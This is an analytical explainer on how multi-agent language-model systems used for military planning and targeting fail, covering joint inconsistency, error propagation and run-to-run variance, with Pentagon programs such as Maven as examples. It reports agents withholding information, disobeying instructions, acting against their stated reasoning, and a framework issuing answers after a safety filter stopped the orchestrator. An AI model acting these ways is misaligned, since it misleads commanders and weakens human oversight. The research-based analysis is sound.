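# Failure modes of multi-agent language-model systems in military command and control

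## What are multi-agent systems in command and control?

A multi-agent system is a group of artificial intelligence (AI) agents that divide up a task and pass work to one another. In military command and control, the agents do work that headquarters staff would otherwise do, such as searching intelligence reports, drafting plans, proposing targets and allocating supplies, and a commander receives the results. The United States is developing or fielding several such systems. Multi-agent systems can fail in ways that a single program does not. Agents can each do their part well and still produce a plan that does not fit together. One agent's error can spread to others that rely on its output, and several agents can make the same mistake at once. Their recommendations can also push a conflict toward escalation, an increase in its intensity or scope.

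### Agents and orchestrators

The basic component is a language model, which has learned from large amounts of text to read and write natural language. By itself, it takes in text and returns text. An agent is a language model with a goal, tools and memory, which allow it to take several steps on its own. Its tools are the databases, sensors and software it can call, and its memory is what it retains between steps or sessions. For example, a language model can summarize a report on an enemy brigade, while an agent assigned to track the brigade can query a database, find that the last sighting is two days old, request a satellite image and use it to revise its estimate.

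An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task into parts, assigns each part to another agent, called a subagent, and combines the results. A handoff is the point at which one agent's output becomes another agent's input. A system's topology is the pattern of which agents pass information to which others. An orchestrator and its subagents form a hierarchy. Other systems are arranged as a chain, or as a group in which every agent can communicate with every other.

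Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that orchestrators and subagents often hand off work in natural language instead of structured data. This makes omissions harder to catch, because software can reject a form with an empty time or location field, while a paragraph of English can omit a condition and still read as complete.

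The same paper distinguishes three levels of system: the model, the agent built around it, and the deployed system, which includes all the agents, their human operators and the organization they work in. Some behavior appears only at the level of the deployed system, and testers may be unable to trace it to any one component.

### Command, control and the work of a staff

Command and control (C2) is a commander's exercise of authority and direction over forces. Richard and colleagues distinguish command, which sets the intent and the initial conditions, from control, which adjusts those conditions as events unfold. For example, ordering a force to take a town by Friday is command, while sending a second company when the first gets stuck at a river is control. The commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, which subordinates use to judge what to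 do when the plan no longer fits the situation.

A staff spends much of its effort on the common operating picture, which is the shared display of where forces are and what is happening, and on courses of action, which are candidate plans. It usually offers the commander several courses of action to compare.

Agents can work on either product. In one scenario from Richard and colleagues, an agent maintains the common operating picture for a group of warships. It draws on surface radar, aircraft, submarine acoustic sensors and allied reports, and chooses which to query based on where it estimates the gaps are. When the watch changes, the incoming officer inherits the picture. This work gives the agent some authority, even though it looks clerical, because the agent's choice of sources determines what information the commander has to reason with. A headquarters can hand over that authority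 without anyone having decided to.

Planning starts with mission analysis, in which the staff states the problem before anyone proposes a solution. *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models on this task, lists what the staff must produce under American joint doctrine:

- the tasks that the order specifies, those it implies, and those that are essential
- the limits on what the force must and must not do
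- the facts, and the assumptions that planning needs in order to continue
- the information the commander still lacks
- the risks to the mission and to the force
- the mission, restated in one sentence

This work has no single correct answer, so two analyses can differ in wording and emphasis and both be sound. But an analysis that leaves out a useful point differs from one that confidently states something wrong, even if both would score about the same for completeness on a checklist.

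### One planning request, step by step

Suppose a joint task force has orders to secure a port and the road inland from it within four days. A second brigade will land at the port on day five. An enemy reserve force is about a day's march away, across a river. The river has several crossings, but only the bridge on the main road can carry heavy trucks, and the task force's supplies must come over it. The division of labor in this example comes from Richard and colleagues, but the port, the bridge and the numbers are illustrative.

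A staff planner gives the orchestrator the order from higher headquarters and asks for three courses of action. The orchestrator begins with mission analysis. A military order has standard paragraphs on the situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and control. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes how software can extract the higher commander's intent and the specified tasks directly from that text but has to infer the remaining tasks. Here the specified tasks are to secure the port and the road. The implied tasks are to hold the bridge and to keep the enemy reserve away until the second brigade has landed. The port must stay usable, which rules out heavy bombardment of the docks. The orchestrator also records the assumption that the reserve has not yet moved. A mistake at this stage makes flawed courses of action much more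 likely, because every later step builds on the mission analysis.

The orchestrator then writes a brief for each of three subagents.

| Subagent | Question it receives | What it consults | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | Can the force keep moving for four days? | Fuel and ammunition stocks, available trucks, road data | Yes, with 60 truckloads a day over the main bridge; one day of fuel in reserve |
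| Strike | How can the force keep the enemy reserve away from the port? | Target lists, available aircraft and munitions | Three options: attack the reserve's fuel depot, attack its vehicles on the march, or destroy the river crossings; an attack on moving vehicles needs a drone overhead |
| Intelligence collection | What does the commander still need to find out, and with which sensors? | Drone schedules, satellite passes, recent reports | Both available drones in use, one over the port and one over the road; a satellite image of the reserve every twelve hours |

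Each subagent returns its answer as a few paragraphs of text. It receives the other two answers only if the orchestrator forwards them, so in this arrangement the system compares all three at the merge step. The answers conflict. Destroying every crossing would stop the enemy reserve but also remove the bridge that the supply plan depends on. Attacking vehicles on the march would require a drone that the collection plan has already placed elsewhere.

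A competent merge would deal with both problems. Under the first course of action, the force might attack the fuel depot and leave the drones where they are. Under the second, it might attack the column on the march, using the drone from the port and leaving the docks unwatched for some hours. Under the third, it might destroy the smaller crossings, spare the main bridge and post a ground unit to block it. The orchestrator attaches estimates of time, fuel and risk to each plan, and the commander chooses one, changes it or sends all three back.

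In the scenario that Richard and colleagues describe, the system keeps its planning history across sessions and updates the options without waiting for a human to prompt it. If a satellite image on day two shows the enemy reserve moving, the assumption from the mission analysis no longer holds. The orchestrator then requests new strike options, while the earlier supply and collection answers stay in memory and still shape the plan.

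Richard and colleagues present their architecture as an illustration of how such a system could work and do not claim that any deployed command system takes this form. It is a reasonable guide to the kind of division of labor that program descriptions suggest.

### Maven Smart System

Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's flagship software platform for intelligence and targeting. It came out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 to bring AI to military users, initially by searching drone video for objects of interest. The main contractor is Palantir, a data-analysis company. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a single map-based interface that combines drone and satellite imagery, radar, signals intelligence and documents. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. In the Pentagon's public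 demonstrations, a user selects a target the software has detected, compares the aircraft or other weapons that could reach it by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches its effects, all in the same program. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, reports that the department's AI chief said Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. American forces used Maven heavily in the 2026 campaign against Iran.

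Language models were a later addition to Maven. Citing unpublished Palantir documentation, CSIS lists Maven Threads, for working with documents that users upload; Maven Agent Studio, which provides interactive assistants that can access an organization's own information and tools; and Maven Logic, for building functions that run on language models without writing code. These vendor descriptions establish that Maven includes agents, but not that those agents delegate work to one another as the agents in the planning example do.

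Maven's use has grown quickly by all accounts, but the reported figures are hard to reconcile. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir claims that the number has doubled every six months for more than two years, and CSIS used that claim to estimate roughly 80,000 users by May 2026. Cameron Stanley (2026), chief digital and AI officer of the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), gave a lower figure of "over 50 thousand" in a *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee on May 14. He also cited a fourfold increase in users but gave no starting figure. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that deputy undersecretary James Mazol said in September that users had gone from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000. Neither official defined a user, so their counts may include both people who open the map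 once a month and people who approve targets with it every day.

Maven is becoming permanent while the models inside it change. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered that it become a program of record, which gives it its own formal place in the budget. Its language-model features had run on Anthropic's model Claude until a dispute over contract terms led the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, by September, officials were preparing to move all classified AI work to other models by October. After such a change, a user may see the same screen and buttons while a different model produces the answers.

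### Agent Network and GenAI.mil

Agent Network comes closer to a multi-agent system for command and control. The Department of War launched it in June 2026 with the commands responsible for the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds." The department says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The program builds on Palantir's work for Maven and on orchestration software from Lumbra.

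That official assurance covers the final choice of a target, but not how much the agents do beforehand. In the planning example, the commander also makes the decision, but the agents choose the three plans the commander considers. The department also promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, but the announcement gives no results.

GenAI.mil, the department's general portal for commercial AI models, is much larger and mostly more mundane. Stanley told Congress in May 2026 that it had over 1.2 million users and had deployed over 60,000 agents through a feature called Agent Factory. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026), a commentary from August, gives 1.5 million users. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the portal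 at the end of August.

Nothing in Stanley's statement suggests that the 60,000 agents work together in a single network. His examples are looking up provisions of the US Code and giving guidance on the law of armed conflict, which he presents as a replacement for static manuals. Many of these agents may be closer to a chatbot given relevant information than to the subagents of a planning system. The figure is better evidence of how easily personnel can now create agents than of how many agents are used in command.

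### Thunderforge and the 36 percent claim

Thunderforge is the program most like the planning example. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, announced it in March 2025 for the commands in the Pacific and Europe. Scale AI leads the work, with Microsoft and the weapons company Anduril. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the system would draft operations plans and orders, wargame courses of action automatically, and compare their advantages and risks. IEEE Spectrum's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* describes several agents that critique a plan from the standpoint of different military domains, run analyses in parallel, and flag weaknesses that human planners have missed. The Pacific command tried some of these functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025, when the project was still at an early stage.

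Later claims for its performance come from the vendor, and the test behind them is not public. An advertisement for a Scale AI eBook, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, promises to cut planning time by 36 percent. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of a Breaking Defense item about the same eBook, reports that planning teams completed mission analysis 36 percent faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups, in independent testing by "a leading defense research organization." Neither the advertisement nor the digest names that organization or gives the number of teams, the task or how quality was judged. The advertisement also overstates the result by claiming a 36 percent saving in "strategic and operational planning time," when the reported saving was in mission analysis, which is only one step in planning.

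At the Army's Command and General Staff College, instructors or researchers compared a traditional human staff with an AI-augmented one on the same task, using agents they had developed on a Palantir platform. The account in Small Wars Journal (2026) reports gains in efficiency and good text products, along with a continuing need for human oversight. These results make a time saving in mission analysis plausible, but they cannot confirm a number for Thunderforge because the experiment used different software.

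Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (2026), which urges NATO's European members to adopt such systems, is similarly inconsistent. It calls agents "already proven" in American pilot systems but elsewhere describes the planning systems as under development and testing, and it leaves the operational evidence to later papers.

### Other teams of agents

Army Cyber Command has given one of the clearest official descriptions of agents with separate roles. Its Task Force Lexington, set up in April 2026, began with agents for a handful of jobs, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, the command's head, said that by October it had "mapped out" a whole Cyber Protection Team made up of agents (DefenseScoop, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, 2026). The agents start in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and the task force gradually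 lets them into the Army's own network. Human operators check their work and retrain them between tasks. Eubank said that none had "strayed to this point" and that the command intends to reduce the guardrails step by step. The command's ambitions also include offense. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents that show the military trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack adversaries.

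Researchers are also building planning aids. In July, the Army took COA-GPT, which generates and compares options for planners, to a large exercise in California, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. Engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory have prototyped a team of agents for mission planning.

Official sources on NATO describe shared infrastructure more than shared agents. Stanley describes the Sky Blue Environment, which US European Command developed with his office and which the United States, NATO and the European Union use to coordinate security assistance and training for Ukraine, as a place for collaboration and data, not as a multi-agent system. European Command is also working with his office on an "Agentic Warfighting" initiative, but he gives little detail about it in his statement. NATO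 allies also use Maven, according to CSIS. For its British example, Scale AI proposes using agents to direct sensors and write alerts for Atlantic Bastion, a network that Britain and its allies are deploying to watch for undersea threats in the North Atlantic.

### What remains undisclosed

Officials have released a fair number of figures on users, agents, targets and time saved, but much less about how the systems work or how often they are wrong. The announcement of Agent Network does not give the number of agents, their topology, the models they run on or the form of their handoffs. It contains no error rate for single agents or for the options that reach a commander. It also does not cover what happens when two agents return incompatible answers, which was the hardest part of the job in the planning example.

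Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices from public documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, and they caution that classified programs may already address apparent gaps. They ran no experiments. The direct evidence on how teams of agents fail comes largely from civilian systems, and according to them, nobody has yet tested those findings under command-and-control conditions.

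## Why do teams fail when each agent does its part?

In the planning example, the orchestrator caught the conflict between a strike option that would destroy every river crossing and a supply plan that needed the main bridge. Even if it had missed the conflict, each subagent would have answered its own question correctly. Richard and colleagues use the term "joint inconsistency" for outputs that are valid separately but contradict one another. The civilian experiments on such failures, in tasks such as coding, math and customer service, are better evidence of how these failures happen than of how often they would happen in a headquarters.

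### The bridge problem

Suppose the orchestrator puts both answers into one course of action, and aircraft destroy the crossings at the end of day one. The supply plan counts on 60 truckloads a day for four days, so 180 of the 240 never arrive. The force burns its one day of spare fuel on day two and stops two days before its deadline.

The supply plan works only if the bridge stands through day four, while the strike option works only if the bridge is down before the enemy reaches it. Either condition can hold, but not both. The conflict is easy to miss because one answer mentions "the river crossings" and the other "the main bridge," so the orchestrator has to work out that the bridge is one of the crossings.

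Testing either subagent alone would not reveal the fault. Testers would ask the strike subagent about the enemy force, then check that aircraft could reach the crossings and that the enemy could not get across after the strike. They would check the supply subagent's arithmetic against a map on which the bridge is still standing, and both subagents would pass. A more accurate model in either role could return the same answer, because the information needed to see the conflict is in the other agent's output.

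Engineers usually test parts first, then focus on the connections between them. Richard and colleagues argue that this works when designers have specified the connections in advance. Agents connect through text that one agent writes during the run and another interprets, so testers cannot know beforehand exactly what an agent will receive. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) similarly concludes that accidents can come from interactions among controllers that all work as designed, so checking components cannot replace checking the system. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) also write that agents that are each safe may not be safe as a group.

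Comparing the agents' answers two at a time can also miss a conflict. The task force's two drones are enough for any two of three tasks (watching the port, watching the road and attacking the enemy column), but not for all three.

Human planners would have a good chance of finding the bridge problem during ordinary work. The officer who wanted to destroy the bridge would discuss the target with the officer sending trucks over it, who would object. Richard and colleagues argue that an orchestrator removes this check when it takes over coordination from staff officers. They infer this from the design of such systems and have no measurements of how many conflicts a human staff catches. Staffs also miss conflicts, and software could compare every supply route with every target much faster than an officer. But someone has to think of building that comparison, whereas the supply officer would object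 without anyone planning for it.

### Fourteen failure modes

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) published the most widely used classification of these failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They collected 1,642 traces, which are complete records of what the agents wrote and did during a run. The traces came from seven frameworks: ChatDev, MetaGPT, HyperAgent, AppWorld, AG2, Magentic-One and OpenManus. A framework is the software that carries messages between agents, calls their tools and controls which agent acts next. The tasks were coding, math and general assistance, and the models came from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families.

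Human experts read 150 traces and built the categories from the failures they found. Several annotators then labeled the same traces independently and refined the definitions until they largely agreed. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* reports their agreement as a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Reading every trace by hand would have taken too long, so a language model, OpenAI's o1, labeled the full set using the experts' categories. Its agreement with the human experts was lower, at 0.77. Because the shares below come from the model's labels, small differences between failure modes mean little.

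| Group | Share of failures | Failure modes, with each one's share |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%); not recognizing when to stop (12.4%); disobeying the task instructions (11.8%); losing the conversation history (2.8%); disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.4% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%); drifting off the task (7.4%); not asking for clarification (6.8%); restarting the conversation (2.2%); ignoring another agent's input (1.9%); withholding information (0.9%) |
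| Task verification | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%); checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%); finishing too early (6.2%) |

Some later papers, including *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), give shares of 41.77, 36.94 and 21.30 percent. Those figures come from an earlier version of the study with just over 200 traces.

System design issues are flaws in the instructions or the setup of the team. In the planning example, the collection subagent might keep requesting the same satellite image because its brief does not define when the picture is good enough. Inter-agent misalignment covers breakdowns in communication and coordination. A planner might request fuel for "the brigade" when the plan contains two, and the supply subagent might pick one without asking. Task verification covers work that ends too soon or that nobody checks properly. An orchestrator might confirm that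 every course of action includes a timeline, a fuel estimate and a list of risks, but never compare the supply routes with the targets.

The bridge problem has no category of its own. The closest communication failures are ignoring another agent's input and withholding information, which together make up less than 3 percent of all failures. Neither fits the example well, because the two subagents never received each other's answers. An annotator would more likely attribute the failure to the orchestrator's missing check. So the 32.4 percent for inter-agent misalignment does not measure how often agents' answers are jointly inconsistent. The largest component of that figure is agents acting against their own stated reasoning, which a single agent can do alone. The percentages are also shares of all failures, not the probability that a run will fail.

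A system can fail for lack of a check even when it already has the information it needs. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs from public collections, including some from Cemri and colleagues. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. The bridge problem is similar, because the supply answer already names the bridge.

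Such failures may be harder to notice in military planning than they were in these experiments, because a long-range plan has no known correct answer to check it against. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that software is unusually easy to check, because a program can test the output and errors surface quickly.

### Do newer models still fail in these ways?

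The models that Cemri and colleagues tested are several generations old, and nobody appears to have repeated their full count of failures with the strongest models of late 2026. Smaller studies suggest that some of the simpler failures are disappearing but coordination problems remain.

Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, tested a feature that requires a model to write a plan in a fixed format before it answers. On 100 math problems, the small model GPT-OSS-20B broke the format 49 percent of the time, and its accuracy fell from 80 to 48 percent. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 never broke the format, but the feature did not make them more accurate, and it multiplied Opus 5's running time by 9 to 15.

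Orogat and colleagues attribute most of the lost accuracy in weaker models to formatting errors. But GPT-4.1 made no formatting errors and its accuracy on the same math problems still fell from 86 to 60 percent, so a plan can make the answer worse even when software accepts it.

Researchers still find Cemri's categories useful for newer systems. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) applies them to runs with GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, both small by current standards. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of forecasting agents in which later agents gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier evidence had any substance.

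*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that each hold private information, as the systems of different coalition partners might. Some of Cemri's failure modes cannot occur there. For example, the agents cannot lose a shared conversation history because they have none. Failing to ask for clarification becomes a more serious problem. The paper's list also includes "delegation without integration," which is closer to the bridge problem than most of Cemri's categories are. Its closest match in Cemri's taxonomy is ignoring another agent's input.

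Better models should help most when an agent makes a mistake with information it already has. A strong orchestrator that reads both answers would probably notice that the strike plan destroys the supply route. Such conflicts are harder to catch when a plan involves dozens of subagents and hundreds of unstated assumptions, and the orchestrator receives only summaries. None of these studies tested that case in a military setting.

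### Framework and model

A team's performance also depends on the framework that connects its agents. *MASEval* (Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) tested the same team designs in three frameworks, each with three models of similar price. The six sets of tasks covered teamwork, bargaining, research and resistance to attack. The average gap between the best and worst scores was 14.2 percentage points when the model changed and 12.4 when the framework changed. In two of the six sets, the framework made the larger difference.

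The results for one set, on coordinating business travel, show why neither choice makes sense alone. The scores are the percentage of goals the team achieved.

| Framework | Gemini 3.0 Flash | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents | 84.0 | 59.8 | 90.4 |
| LangGraph | 85.8 | 60.8 | 68.3 |
| LlamaIndex | 74.7 | 71.0 | 59.5 |

Each model did best in a different framework. Emde and colleagues traced one of the poor results to how GPT-5-mini interacted with the smolagents framework, which requires a tool call at every step. This requirement led the model to keep asking the user for clarification. When it reached the limit on questions, it misread the error message and repeated the same call up to 23 times. The other models did not do this in smolagents, nor did GPT-5-mini in the other frameworks.

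All three models in the study came from the same price tier, and Emde and colleagues expect that the choice of model would matter more in a comparison between cheap and expensive ones. The finding is still directly relevant to Maven, where the Pentagon has been replacing the models behind an existing platform. Test results for the old combination of model and platform do not establish how the new one will behave, even if the replacement model scores higher by itself.

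*MASBench* (2026) examines teams in which each agent has only part of the information. Of two general-purpose frameworks, AgentVerse did better in most scheduling tests and CAMEL in most games. Neither adapted automatically to how the information was split. A headquarters has the same problem whenever its intelligence, supply and strike agents use separate databases.

Orogat and colleagues compared nine frameworks and found several other effects that matter for staff work:

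- **Speed.** Asked "What is 2+2?", a model took about half a second when called directly and 30.6 seconds inside Concordia, a framework for social simulation. A stripped-down version of the same design took about half a second, so the delay came from the implementation.
- **Roles.** Telling GPT-4o-mini that it was a data scientist or an engineer barely changed its results on data-analysis tasks. Giving it an expert's procedure raised its score on one dataset from about 42 to at least 96 out of 100. Naming a subagent "logistics officer" may achieve little unless designers also give it the procedure that a logistics officer follows.
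- **Memory.** None of the frameworks had a built-in way to revise or remove an outdated fact. On tests that required this, the best design scored about 20 out of 100. After an enemy destroys a bridge, such a system could keep both the old report and the new one and plan with either.

Topology also had large effects in these experiments. Most configurations ran only once, so the large differences are more trustworthy than the small ones.

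Frameworks can produce answers that no agent wrote. Wang and colleagues found this in 26 of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One. The model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator, but the framework still issued a final answer. In a headquarters, a commander could similarly see a recommendation that did not come from any agent's analysis.

### When a better design is only a lucky run

Run-to-run variance is the difference between results when the same system repeats the same task. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, measured it almost by accident. They had built a shared record of failed attempts to keep agents from repeating one another's mistakes. In one version, agents received a summary of past failures at the start of a task. In another, the software warned an agent whenever it tried something that had already failed. A third version did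 not use the record.

The record was empty on the first attempt at each task, so all three versions should have performed alike. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy inspected the code and compared the opening requests byte for byte to confirm that the setups matched. They then ran each version on 100 customer-service tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, and later repeated the whole comparison.

In the first round, the version with summaries beat the version with warnings by 18 percentage points, a statistically significant difference. In the second round, the version with summaries trailed by 3 points. The settings were as close to deterministic as the service allowed, but the model's replies and the simulated customer's messages still varied slightly. Small differences early in a conversation led to different outcomes.

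Kaliyev and Maryanskyy combined the two rounds and estimated that matched systems could plausibly differ by up to about 15 points on this test. Of the gains reported for ten recent coordination designs, seven were below this range and one was inside it. Their own two designs also showed no advantage on the second attempt, when the record was in use, as all three versions succeeded on 54 percent of tasks.

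The seven designs may still be useful. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy did not rerun them, and they measured the variance with one model on one set of tasks. The figure did not hold in their smaller trials with another model and another task. Richard and colleagues overstate the result when they say it shows that the designs' effects are smaller than those systems' own variability, which nobody measured. Still, a small gain from a single comparison is weak evidence that one design is better. To show that it is, its developers would need to run both designs repeatedly with the same model and tasks, and find a gain larger than the difference between two copies of the same system.

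Detecting a small gain can take a lot of testing. About 30 of every 100 tasks came out differently between the version without the record and the version with warnings, even though the setups matched. With that much variation, a standard calculation puts the requirement at more than 900 paired tasks for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points. Few military exercises could supply that many comparable planning problems.

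The same caution applies to the framework comparisons. Emde and colleagues measured the gap between the best and worst of three scores, and chance alone would produce some gap. They acknowledge this noise, so they rely on averages. The 31-point difference for Claude Haiku 4.5 on travel tasks is hard to attribute to chance, but a difference of 2 or 3 points in the same table could easily reverse in another run.

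Variance also limits how much planners can infer about the next plan from one successful test. Richard and colleagues describe two staffs that give the same problem to the same system and receive different options, though neither staff makes a mistake. The bridge conflict might appear in only one set. If it appeared in one plan out of ten, testers who ran the system ten times would still have about a 35 percent chance of never seeing it.

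## How does one agent's error spread?

Unlike the bridge problem, error propagation starts with one agent's mistake. The agent gets something wrong, or writes down a guess as if it were a fact, and other agents build on it. How far the error spreads depends on how often later agents catch it, which they are much more likely to do if they can still reach the evidence behind it.

### The watch-rotation case

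In the warship scenario from Richard and colleagues, the system's memory stores sensor reports and the system's own inferences from earlier reports without labeling which is which. When the watch changes, the relieving officer receives both as a single account of the situation.

Suppose a ship's radar loses a contact at 3:10 a.m. The contact was heading south toward a strait, and its size and speed suggested a patrol boat. The agent that maintains the picture projects the track forward and enters "patrol boat, 12 miles north of the strait, heading south." The estimate is reasonable, but the entry looks exactly like a radar sighting. At 4:00 a second agent writes the summary for the new watch. It has to compress fifty entries, and this one isn't marked as uncertain, so it writes "one patrol boat approaching the strait." A third agent, which allocates aircraft, reads the summary and recommends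 sending the only available helicopter to the strait. In fact the contact was a fishing boat that turned back at 3:20, and the helicopter has left another approach unwatched.

Only the first agent handled the radar data. The second summarized its input accurately, and the third made a sensible recommendation for the situation it read about. The officer could ask where the entry came from, but would first need a reason to doubt it.

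The design may also make the system less likely to run the check that would expose the mistake. The system queries sensors where it has gaps in its data, and an entry for a patrol boat fills one. If the system had recorded the contact as lost, it would be more likely to query the sensors again.

Richard and colleagues note that normal configuration control would not trigger a retest, because the software version has not changed. Clearing the memory at every watch would remove the old inferences, but also the continuity the system is meant to provide. A less drastic measure is to label every entry with its source and whether it is an observation or an inference. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the annotating model rated source records as the most direct remedy in 20, more than any other control. Nobody reran those tasks with source records. On the warship, the label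 would help only if the summary agent kept it.

### A simple model of a chain

Suppose agents work in a chain, and each receives only the output of the one before. Each agent adds a new error with probability e and catches an inherited one with probability c. If P(k) is the probability that the output of agent number k contains an error, then:

P(k) = e + (1 − e)(1 − c)P(k − 1), starting from P(0) = 0

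The first term covers errors the agent adds. The second covers cases in which the agent adds no error but inherits one and fails to catch it. The table uses an illustrative error rate of 2 percent per agent (e = 0.02).

| Chance of catching an inherited error | Error rate after 5 agents | After 10 agents | In a very long chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (c = 0) | 9.6% | 18.3% | Approaches 100% |
| 10% (c = 0.1) | 7.9% | 12.1% | About 17% |
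| 50% (c = 0.5) | 3.8% | 3.9% | About 4% |

In a long chain, the error rate levels off when agents add errors as fast as they remove them. If each agent adds an error with probability e and catches an existing one with probability c, the rate settles at roughly e/(e + c). When c is much larger than e, doubling c helps about as much as halving e. Weak checking helps little in a short chain. With e = 0.02 and c = 0.1, five agents produce an error 7.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.6 percent without checking.

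The model assumes that every agent has the same e and c, and that each catches errors independently of the others. Agents with shared blind spots would have a lower c than separate tests of each one suggest. The model also assumes that an error is as easy to catch at the tenth agent as at the second, but on the warship the evidence disappears at the first handoff. If the first agent in a chain of five makes an error and each later agent has a 50 percent chance of catching it, the error survives about 6 percent of the time. If only the second agent can catch it, with the same 50 percent chance, the error survives 50 percent of the time.

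Treating every output as either right or wrong is another simplification, because errors can grow as they pass between agents, as when each level of a supply chain pads the order it receives. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) instead measures graded responses across several kinds of error and combines them along the path the agents actually used. In that model, the outcome also depends on where the error enters and which agent's output becomes the final answer.

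A system with lasting memory rereads its own earlier output, so an error can keep spreading in it after it would have reached the end of a simple chain of agents. If the error isn't corrected during one watch, it can enter the next night's estimates as background information.

### How often do later agents catch it?

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested a chain of three agents on 673 multiple-choice questions covering programming, logic and standardized exams. A planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the problem with that answer in view, and a critic reviewed the result. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro filled these roles in eight arrangements. All three models are now old, so the differences between roles and tasks are more informative than the scores.

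The planner's error rate ranged from 0.79 percent for Gemini on programming to 40.49 percent for GPT-4o on exam questions, so no single value of e fits every model and task, even within one small study.

Barrak also reports that, as executor, Gemini corrected a wrong answer on 1.27 percent of all questions, GPT-4o on 2.28 percent and Claude on 10.01 percent. These figures are not c, because the total includes questions that the planner had already answered correctly. Barrak describes them as totals across all experiments, but they match whole-number counts from the exam questions alone. Dividing each executor's corrections by the errors it inherited gives a c of about 0.08 for GPT-4o, 0.14 for Gemini and 0.5 for Claude. These estimates are rough because they assume that each planner made about the same number of mistakes in every arrangement.

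Claude's lead is partly due to the errors it received. About two-thirds came from GPT-4o, the weakest planner, while about half of those Gemini received came from another copy of Gemini. So c depends on the pairing of sender and checker, not only on the checker.

In the study's most striking result, structured handoffs, in which each agent passes on its answer in a fixed, validated format, raised the accuracy of a chain of three Claude agents on the programming questions from 61.42 to 97.64 percent. But in the structured version, Claude's error rate as planner was only 3.94 percent before any handoff, compared with 46 percent when it answered the same questions alone. Most of the gain must therefore have come from something other than later agents catching errors, perhaps a different prompt or answer format. Structured handoffs made little difference on logic questions.

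Every agent in Barrak's chain could see the original question and work it out again, but the summary agent on the warship could not check a radar track it never received. Planning offers even fewer chances to check earlier work, and Reid and colleagues single out long-range planning as work in which early errors compound at every later step.

Wang and colleagues followed errors through longer tasks, most of which involved answering questions with web and file tools. The error typically entered 18 percent of the way through the run and led to a visible failure after a median of five recorded hops, with a range of two to eight. A hop is one reuse of the wrong information and can happen inside a single agent, so five hops may involve fewer than five agents. In the common path, much as in the watch-rotation case, one agent forms a wrong belief and sends it to another, and somebody acts on it.

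An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31 percent of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the error. In the chain model, then, an agent counts as catching an error only if it removes it, and a warning alone leaves c at zero. Restoring an earlier saved state would have fixed the problem in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task brief or a stopping rule, and a restart would have repeated it.

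These runs cannot show how often agents catch errors, because Wang and colleagues selected only runs that failed. They also do not report having human annotators check Claude's annotations using the same protocol. The 88 runs that already had a human label for the decisive mistake provide a partial check. Claude placed the error's origin within one step of the labeled mistake in 59 percent of those runs.

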